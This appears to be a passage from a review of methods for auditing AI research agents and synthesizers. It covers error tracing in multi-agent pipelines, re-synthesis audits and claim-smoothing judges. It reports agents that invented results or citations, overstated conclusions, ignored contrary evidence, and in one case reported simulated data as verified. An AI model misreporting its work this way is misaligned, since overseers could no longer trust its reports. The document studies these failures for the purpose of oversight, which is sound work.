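In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the soccer records. They specified in advance which quantity to estimate, which removes much of Engzell's objection. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs, some for invented results. The remaining runs still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on a question about television news and political views they differed on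 the direction of the effect.

On the three datasets, agents encouraged to search aggressively for support endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to look for support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Miao and colleagues found larger effects from belief alone, perhaps because their agents had 100 results to choose from.

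The recorded choices of AI agents can be more informative than those of the human teams. Given only the choices behind each of 4,392 immigration analyses, a program could predict whether the estimate was positive or negative. Shown one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would tell which was which 92% of the time. Predicting the direction of an estimate is easier than predicting its size, and the agents had logged every model they tried. But an overseer cannot rely on a fixed list of choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on these methods, notes that about a third of the decisions recovered from the agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues were not on the list prepared for them, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

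### Models that reread the studies behind Cochrane reviews

Medical reviewers draw conclusions from finished studies instead of raw data. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 language models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of the 284 questions in their test, MedEvidence, compares an outcome under two treatments. A model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient.

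The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. The models did best when the reviewers had found a clear difference and worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the errors show what to test for.

One question was about a trial of daily COVID-19 tests instead of ten days of isolation for children and staff who had been in contact with a case at school. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. None of the 24 models gave this answer. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered that there was no difference and mentioned neither problem. It also cited a result for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections.

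Asking the models for more care did not reliably help. A longer prompt required them to first summarize each study's design and grade its evidence. Some weak models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% of those where none did. Polzak and colleagues concluded that models are not skeptical enough of weak studies. But part of this gap comes from the way it was measured, because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study pointed to. If a question had only one study and the model judged that it didn't point to the reviewers' answer, the model had already disagreed with the reviewers about that study.

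The answer key has problems too. It records "may reduce" as "lower", the same label as for a definite reduction, although "may" signals low certainty. It records "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A cautious model that answered "uncertain" would be marked wrong in both cases. Each Cochrane conclusion is also one team's judgment, which another competent team might not share. Separately, the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and read abstracts of the rest.

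### Does a structured method help?

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve the concluding step by teaching analysts a procedure called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The procedure is meant to stop analysts from looking only for support for the explanation they already prefer.

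Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of training in ACH and then used it, while the others worked in their own way. Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. Bayes' rule gives a correct answer to this task if the facts are treated as independent within each tribe.

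| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability after the evidence | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column measures what the 12 facts contribute. They favor Acanda and Conda about equally, so an analyst who ignores the population shares has almost no way to choose between the two. Conda is nearly six times as likely because there are six times as many Condas. ACH has no step that accounts for population shares.

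Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose Conda, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would give 25%. Only three trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. But the training led more analysts to consider which facts could distinguish between the tribes. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the probabilities these trained analysts gave were slightly less accurate than those the untrained analysts gave.

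Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the contrary evidence, so the experiment tested the method as analysts actually use it. The experiment also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that real cases are messier and that they see no reason for ACH to work better on them. A further weakness is that ACH scores each item of evidence separately, so three reports from one informant would count three times unless the analyst noticed the connection.

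The table is still useful to an overseer, who can compare it with the conclusion in a few minutes. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own final table. An overseer making this comparison would have caught all nine, though a conclusion that matches the table could still be wrong.

### Independent re-synthesis as an audit

How much an overseer can learn from independent re-synthesis depends on whether the synthesizers make the same mistakes.

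Suppose that n synthesizers each estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a drug. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two synthesizers have a correlation of r. Adding up the n errors gives n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding synthesizers shrinks only the second part. At r = 0.6, the average of ten synthesizers still has 64% of one synthesizer's variance. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by only a fifth.

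| Correlation between errors | 2 synthesizers | 5 synthesizers | 10 synthesizers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Two synthesizers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Finding one synthesizer who thinks differently is therefore usually better than adding many similar ones.

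The overseer cannot estimate r, the correlation between the synthesizers' errors, from how closely their answers agree. If each synthesizer's error has variance s², the variance among their answers is on average s²(1 − r), because an error they all share does not make their answers differ. At r = 0.9 this is a tenth of the true error variance, so the answers look more reliable as their errors become more correlated. To estimate r, the overseer needs questions whose answers are known.

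Copies of one AI model probably have highly correlated errors. Their shared training tends to make them accept the same studies and overlook the same flaws. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's answers vary from run to run even with identical settings. Repeated runs average out that variation but do not remove a mistake that every copy makes. The paper recommends using models from at least two companies as well as many runs.

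Different models can also share mistakes. In MedEvidence, one model gave no valid answers, and the other 23 all missed the same 53 questions. Even if each of the 23 had been wrong 75% of the time, a pessimistic assumption, independent errors would have made all of them miss only about

284 × 0.75²³ ≈ 0.4

questions. Some of the 53 may have had faulty answers in the key or needed information missing from the abstracts. But an overseer who took a unanimous vote as proof would have had no warning about any question on which the models also agreed on the same wrong answer.

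Miao and colleagues use re-synthesis to measure how unusual a reported result is. They collect many analyses that pass review and calculate the *m-value*, which is twice the share of those analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. For the immigration question, 13.5% of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the collection. Building the collection cost about $100, and a second one built with another company's model produced nearly the same ranking of the human results.

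An m-value does not show whether a result is right. An expert who notices a flaw that everyone else has missed will get an unusual answer, and so a low m-value, while a wrong result can have a high m-value if most of the analyses in the collection share a flaw.

Bertran and colleagues suggest a narrower audit, in which AI analysts follow the method described in a published study. They tried this with one team's method from the soccer project, and the new estimates clustered around the original. A wide scatter would have meant that the original conclusion depended on choices the team had not written down. The audit can show that a method was incompletely described, but not whether the method was good.

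In a full re-synthesis, the overseer should also withhold any hint of the expected answer. Both synthesizers should answer the same precisely worded question, or the overseer may mistake a difference in definitions for an error. If they still disagree, the overseer can change one choice at a time until the answers match, as the soccer organizers did when they had teams remove league and club. The choice that caused the disagreement may be a mistake. If it is instead one on which competent people can reasonably differ, the report should give both answers.

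## Tracing errors through AI research agents

Comparing two conclusions can show an overseer that a pipeline has gone wrong without showing where. When the pipeline uses AI agents, the overseer can often locate the error from their trace logs. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to trace errors in finished reports back to the agents that introduced them. They studied MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which in May 2026 were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks.

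### Who does what in AI-Q and MS-Agent

AI-Q and MS-Agent both use searchers, researchers and an orchestrator, but they divide the work differently.

| Job | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A planner (GPT-5.2) writes an outline, using search results | The orchestrator (GPT-5) writes a plan before anyone has searched |
| Searching | A search service, Tavily, returns excerpts from three pages and one answer summarizing them | GPT-5 nano summarizes each page separately and picks excerpts |
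| Note-taking | Researchers (Nemotron Nano 30B) write notes with citations | Researchers (GPT-5 mini) write notes, each with a list of sources |
| Drafting | The orchestrator (GPT-5.2) writes the report | A reporter (GPT-5 mini) writes one chapter at a time |
| Editing | The orchestrator revises its own text | The orchestrator edits the reporter's draft |

Both systems use their strongest model for the orchestrator, which works mainly from other agents' notes and drafts. They use weaker models for the agents closer to the sources. TrajectoryKit instead uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role.

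NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists citation verification among AI-Q's features, but Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q's citations supported only 58.7% of the report sentences that needed them. The figure was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

### Testing a sentence against what its author had read

The usual citation check compares the final report with the source pages. It can show that a citation fails, but not which agent caused the failure. Hirsch and colleagues instead tested each sentence against the material that its author had received. They assumed that this material was correct, so that an agent would not get the blame for mistakes it inherited. A language model, GPT-5 mini, carried out the test:

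1. It copies every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the agent *relied on uncited input*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If it finds none, the fault is a *missing citation*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, the sentence has *insufficient citations*.

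In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator wrote that Berkshire Hathaway expected in 1992 to keep most of its major holdings, whatever their price. The researcher's note had cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator dropped the citation. In another case, a researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment in AI and for the statement that this was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The press release supported only the first figure, and the second came from documents the researcher had read but did not cite.

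To trace an error in a finished report, the method starts with a sentence that its citations do not support and tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator's sentence fails, the trace ends there. Otherwise, the method finds the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the test on that agent's sentence, continuing until it finds a fault or reaches a source document.

One trace led back to AI-Q's search service. The service's answer about a new US Space Force office included a commitment to share tracking data with NASA and allied partners, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned one. A researcher repeated part of the claim and attached the addresses of real articles. The orchestrator summarized the researcher's note faithfully and kept the addresses, so its sentence passed the test.

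In a second trace, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that were not in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a vague statement about "scheduled bounds," which was harder to recognize as false. A technical reader might have caught the error by trying the commands, but the final report omitted them.

### Why the orchestrator has fewer faults but more of the surviving errors

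Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 tasks. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each task to measure how often each agent made mistakes, and separately traced the errors in the final reports.

| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
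| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

The AI-Q figures look contradictory because the two percentages are based on different sentences. The mistake rate covers a sample of everything an agent wrote, including notes the orchestrator never used. The last column covers only the errors readers of the report would see.

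A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that each of 100 sentences in an AI-Q report rests on one sentence from a researcher, and that the orchestrator picks those sentences without regard to quality. The orchestrator makes a mistake in 31 of the 100. Of the other 69, 71% rest on a faulty researcher sentence, which adds 49 errors. The orchestrator would then be the origin of

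31 / (31 + 49) ≈ 39%

of the errors, far below the actual 84.7%. To reach that figure, only about 8% of the research behind the other 69 sentences could have led to errors in the report.

The orchestrator probably ignores many bad notes. AI-Q attaches the original excerpts to each note, so the orchestrator can use those instead. Some researcher mistakes also stop counting as errors because the standard of comparison changes. Hirsch and colleagues compared a researcher's sentence with the excerpts that researcher had received, but they compared the final report with the source documents. A sentence that goes beyond the excerpt may still match the rest of the page.

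The tracing rules also favor the researchers. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator before reaching the invention. (The calculation above already allows for this.) The rules also assign the error to the orchestrator when it uses a sentence that a researcher failed to cite. So the 84.7% reflects which agent could last have prevented each error, which is useful for deciding where to put a check but doesn't show that AI-Q's researchers are reliable.

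Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 6.4% of samples in AI-Q and MS-Agent, and in 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search answers, which combine several pages, had mistakes in 62.0%. The systems used different models for this work, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that errors become more common when an agent has to combine sources. An overseer who treats everything before the orchestrator as simple evidence-gathering will miss this pattern.

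### Lost citations and invented claims

A true sentence that has lost its citation is much less harmful than an invented one, but both lower the citation score. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 200 of the errors in final reports. Of these, 70% were citation faults and 30%, or about 60, were hallucinations. The researcher agents introduced 35 errors, about 13 of them hallucinations, so the orchestrator was also the main source of hallucinations in the final reports.

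In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation faults. Some occurred because the final report cited the identification codes of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A developer could fix these without changing the argument.

In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors, and a common one was a precise statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it. Yet TrajectoryKit did about as well as MS-Agent on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so an overseer who relied on that score would not have noticed the difference in their errors.

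Hirsch and colleagues think the models are a better explanation for this than how the systems divide the work, because the agents running weaker models hallucinated more. They did not test that explanation by giving different models the same role.

They also tried two repairs to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator only the excerpts from the cited pages. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information.

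| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 52.4 | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 52.6 | 69.6% | 91.0% |

(Recall is the share of sentences whose citations support them, and precision measures how many of the citations are relevant.)

Both repairs add little overhead, and neither noticeably lowered report quality. But each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. If the three sets of results were independent, the standard error of each gain would be 5 to 6 points, about as large as the gain itself. Since all three versions answered the same tasks, comparing them task by task might give a more precise estimate.

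The added instruction also changed which errors remained. Missing citations fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%. With the orchestrator making fewer citation mistakes, the share of all errors that came from the researchers, who supply its evidence, rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

### How far to trust the labels

To check the method, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third person settling disagreements. The automated label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Before arbitration, the two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.71, so the task is hard for humans too. With only 50 sentences, the true match rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. Nobody made the same check on the other two systems.

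Errors can accumulate along a trace. To blame a researcher correctly, the method has to be right about the orchestrator's sentence and then about the researcher's. If each test were independently right 76% of the time, both would be right 58% of the time. The actual figure is probably higher, because some disagreements are only about the type of fault, such as whether a citation is missing or insufficient, and don't change which agent gets the blame.

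The sample is also small, with twenty English-language tasks from one benchmark. That is enough to show that AI-Q's orchestrator is a major source of errors, but its exact share of them could change considerably with other tasks. The method also leaves out tables, which often contain a report's most important numbers.

### Faithful sentences that weigh the evidence badly

Like an input check, the method cannot reveal omitted evidence, because it looks for passages that support a sentence but not for passages that contradict it. An orchestrator with notes on five trials of a treatment can cite the three that found a benefit, omit the two that did not, and still pass.

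Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 100 runs of each of two open-source systems. It found neglected contradictions, or too much reliance on one source, in 10 runs of Open Deep Research and 23 of Step Deep Research. Unsupported claims were more common, appearing in 25 and 80 runs respectively. GPT-5 also found another fault in all 10 of the Open Deep Research runs with neglected contradictions or overreliance, and in 20 of the 23 from Step Deep Research. An overseer might therefore open most of these reports for another reason, but would still have to check separately for neglected contradictions.

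In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured which retrieved passages agents used. They tested one open-source and five commercial systems on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. They sorted the passages into groups with similar content and compared groups of nearly equal relevance. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six systems showed this preference for repeated evidence. The agents also made less use of evidence found late in the search, even when it was more relevant.

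The preference for repeated evidence may come partly from the scoring. Zhan and colleagues counted a group of passages as used if the agent used any of them, so larger groups had more chances to count. The finding about late evidence does not have this problem, though an agent may have good reason to ignore a late source that only repeats an earlier one.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of gathering and synthesis. They collected 2,790 runs on questions with short, checkable answers, divided each run into segments by stage, and had experts review error labels proposed by language models. The experts found errors in 2.9% of retrieval segments, 60.5% of segments where the agent chose between candidate answers, and 51.8% of segments where it wrote the final answer.

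Part of this gap comes from the labeling rules, which did not count a failed search as an error but did count a segment that reused an earlier mistake. Retrieval segments were therefore less likely to be labeled as errors, while final answers could be labeled that way because of a mistake made much earlier. The gap is probably too large for these rules to explain all of it.

In one of their cases, an agent misused a fact without misquoting anything. The task was to identify a snooker match from clues, including the years when the losing player could have turned professional. The agent settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final, then found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016, which fit the clue. But Zhao had won that match. The agent ran several more searches about the referee without reconsidering its choice. An input check on Zhao's date would have passed, because the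 date was correct and the agent's mistake was applying it to the wrong player.

The experts found at least one of these errors in 97.3% of the failed runs, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. An overseer who reviewed only wrong answers would miss many runs in which an agent reached the right answer by unsound reasoning.

### How far a fault travels

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering questions that required web searches or calculations. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the original fault, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

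They defined the symptom as the failing final output or the end of the run, so these distances do not show when an observer could first have noticed a problem, which was often much earlier. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

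These numbers probably make agents look worse at using contrary evidence than they are, because the study included only failed runs. When an agent noticed the evidence and corrected its mistake, the run would often have succeeded and been excluded. A language model also did all the labeling, and the study did not measure how well it agreed with people using the same instructions. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the model placed the error's origin within one step of the humans' "decisive mistake".

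The distance also varied by system, with a median of 18 steps in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs several specialists, and five in CaptainAgent, whose runs are much shorter. But 55% of the Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written. In those runs, the distance depended partly on when the filter intervened.

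This software fault also shows how easily people tracing an error can blame the wrong component. A text search of the full dataset found 25 Magentic-One runs that ended this way. The dataset's human labelers blamed the orchestrator in four of them and another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in the other 21. None of the agents had written the final answer, though the labelers may have been right that an agent had made a mistake earlier in the run.

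Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on feedback from its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a clear first mistake. Software agents failed to notice 76% of these mistakes, yet they still completed 72% of their tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but completed only 19% of their tasks. Weighing two studies badly produces no error message, so a synthesizer is unlikely to get the help that software agents get.

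The final step is also a poor place to look for the fault. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct when read alone. In about 43% of all failed runs, they could not identify a single turning point, because the failure had built up gradually. An overseer therefore cannot always trace a failure to one agent or step.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which controls could have addressed each fault. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the fault in 74% of the failed runs, and a clear statement of the task, fixed at the start, could have done so in 67%. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the mistake was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would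 have repeated it. These judgments are based on reading the logs, and nobody has yet rerun the tasks with the controls in place.

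## AI reports whose citations hold but whose conclusions do not

A report's conclusion can be wrong even if every sentence passes the citation check, leaving no flagged error to trace. The conclusion may be stronger than the cited sources support, or the agent may have read and cited only one side of the evidence. Huang and colleagues point out that a citation check counts support from one text as support from the scientific literature as a whole.

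A report can be one-sided because the agent never found the other side, or because it found it and left it out. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI research systems debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided if it made no statements for one of the sides. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from You.com's and 94.8% from Microsoft Copilot's. Those systems are now more than a year old. The measure also can't distinguish between the two causes, which need different remedies.

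### Smoothed conclusions

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term *smoothing* for conclusions that are more decisive than their sources allow. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the claim as a whole goes beyond the evidence.

For example, one report discussed a way for institutions to train a shared AI model without pooling their data. It said the technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while strictly preserving privacy. According to the sources, the technique reduces both problems, but the model still gets worse as the data differ more, and attackers can still extract private information. Other reports left out the conditions under which a result held, or combined separate findings into a claim nobody had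 tested. One listed three ways to speed up large models and concluded that together they would keep even the largest models fast, though no source had tried them together.

Many automated fact-checkers pass such claims because they treat all the sources as one body of text and accept a claim if any document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each document separately. In its example, all six claims in an answer have at least one supporting source, so the answer gets a perfect score on the usual check, but four of the claims also have a source that contradicts them. On 2,293 test cases, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real.

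ConflictScore can still miss a conclusion that leaves out a limit on the evidence, because it counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. The twelve-week drug trial in the earlier example does not contradict a report that simply calls the drug safe.

### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

Singha Roy and colleagues built a system called SmoothScore to catch both kinds of overstatement. It works in four stages:

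1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and conditions.
2. A support agent reads each cited document and copies out the passages that back the conclusion. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for passages that contradict or limit it.
3. The system groups the passages by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together whichever document they came from.
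4. A judge, GPT-5, reads the grouped passages and gives the conclusion a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope or the confidence, but keep the direction |
| 4 | Substantially narrow the conclusion, or say that the evidence is mixed |
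| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Scores of 3 and above count as material smoothing, and scores of 4 and above as severe.

The judge's instructions tell it not to count passages. One report predicted that rewarding a model for answers a program can check would become a mainstream way to train reasoning models. The agents found 61 passages in favor and 77 that contradicted or qualified the prediction. The judge gave the prediction a 2. The contrary passages showed that the method works poorly where no program can check the answers, and that rival methods also succeed. A method can have such limits and still become mainstream, so the prediction needed only a caveat. If the report had said that the method always works, a single sound counterexample would have refuted it.

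Reports by Claude Sonnet 5 on one set of questions averaged 6.7 main conclusions and 21.6 sources, or about 145 pairs of conclusion and source. The system goes through each pair three times, once for support, once for objections and once to propose topics, so it needs about 430 document readings per report. Checking 300 separate claims in the same way would take more than 19,000 readings.

### Results for seven systems

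Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table covers the largest set, which has 65 questions about current AI research. Sol is the more capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Luna is the faster one. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents that anyone can run.

| System | Average score | Materially smoothed (3 to 5) | Severely smoothed (4 or 5) | Cited pages opened |
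|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Unknown |

The results on the other three sets were similar. On every set, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially smoothed, and at least 85% of Gemini's were.

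Gemini's reports were also the longest and cited an average of 39 sources, compared with nine for Luna. More sources give the skeptic agent more chances to object, which could raise the score even if the writing were no worse. But the number of sources probably explains little of Gemini's result, because among reports by the same system, those with more sources scored hardly any higher (an overall correlation of 0.03).

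The last column is less informative than it looks. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much the Claude models had read without opening a page. Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and for 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. QUEST opened the most pages, but a second model read them and passed on only what seemed relevant to QUEST's stated goal, so QUEST might never see a qualification elsewhere on the page. Gemini's interface returns only the finished report and its links.

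### How far to trust the judge

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, using the judge's rubric and without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score to 58% of the conclusions and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge gave the same score as the first researcher on 56% and was within one point on 93%, so it agreed with that researcher about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other.

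That agreement is weaker at the threshold that matters most. The first researcher agreed on only 62% of the conclusions that the judge called materially smoothed. The judge also scored the systems further apart. The first researcher's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, a gap of 0.75. The judge's were 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33.

Even if GPT-5 favors its own company's models, that probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 73 conclusions and also put Luna first and Gemini last. Both were much harsher than GPT-5, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5. An overseer can therefore trust the order of these three systems more than any stated percentage of smoothed conclusions. The sample included nothing by Sol, QUEST or the Claude systems, so nobody has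 compared the judge with people on their reports.

### What happens when the agent reads its sources

Singha Roy and colleagues also tried to reduce smoothing by having Luna and Sonnet 5 write reports again on 61 of the questions. In some runs they gave the models the full text of the documents the models had cited the first time. In some they told the models to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements between sources and avoid conclusive language.

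| Version | Luna, materially smoothed | Sonnet 5, materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Some of this improvement may be superficial, because the instructions describe almost exactly what the judge looks for. A model can learn to sound more careful without weighing the evidence any better. But the instructions worked much better when the models also had the documents, so the models were probably using what they read.

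A separate test scored reports against lists, supplied with the questions, of what a good answer should contain. The two models revised their own reports without searching again. With nothing new to read, their scores rose by about one point or less out of 100. With the passages that SmoothScore had collected, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0. These gains were slightly larger than those with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long as the passages. Instead of only rejecting a smoothed conclusion, an overseer can therefore send the passages back to the synthesizer, which seems to help.

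Liu and colleagues had less success with instructions. They gave models passages that contradicted one another and asked for balanced answers. The share of claims with conflicting evidence fell only from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and it rose slightly for another model under one version of the instructions. This may be partly because the measure splits an answer into small claims, and each half of a balanced sentence can still be contradicted by a source.

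### When the first result decides the answer

SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites. An agent that cites only favorable studies can get a perfect 1, so an overseer also has to examine how the agent searched.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether the order of search results affects the answer. They invented small worlds with known facts and asked ten models questions such as who had directed a fictional symposium. The first page of results always contained three documents: one naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one that was irrelevant. They changed only the order of the documents naming the right and wrong people. Each agent could make three moves, and each move was either searching or opening a document.

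Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was detectable in nine of the ten models tested. When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full, their order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

This comparison makes searching look worse than it is. In the example that Xiao and Yu print, three documents name the right person and two name the wrong one, so a model with all five can follow the majority. With three moves, an agent may see only one document on each side, and the sensible response is then to report the conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, but Sol declined in only 8%.

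The models also went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials, but it never gave the wrong answer after doing so. Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Requiring agents to open contrary evidence would probably help Opus 5 but do little for Sol. A trace log showing that an agent opened the contrary document is therefore weak evidence that the document affected its conclusion.

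The wording of the question also mattered. In a second experiment, the user said they believed the answer was a particular person, who was the wrong one, and asked the agent to check. Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points. The share of its runs whose search results included contrary evidence fell by 41 points, partly because a keyword search for the suggested name returns documents that contain that name. Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. An overseer auditing the plan can remove the suggested answer from the question before the agent starts.

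An agent's earlier work can also make it less likely to change its approach. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten unproductive search steps. Qwen3-Next then changed its approach in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. In seven other models, the effect was 4 to 17 percentage points.

The documents in these experiments were only about 18 words long, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real research. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) uses more realistic material, pairing each medical question with one supporting and one contradicting document. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a way to prevent an early result from having too much influence. When an agent's next step is unclear, the paper's HypoSearch system writes several hypotheses, searches for each one separately and compares the results before choosing a direction.

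### Estimating what the whole pool would say

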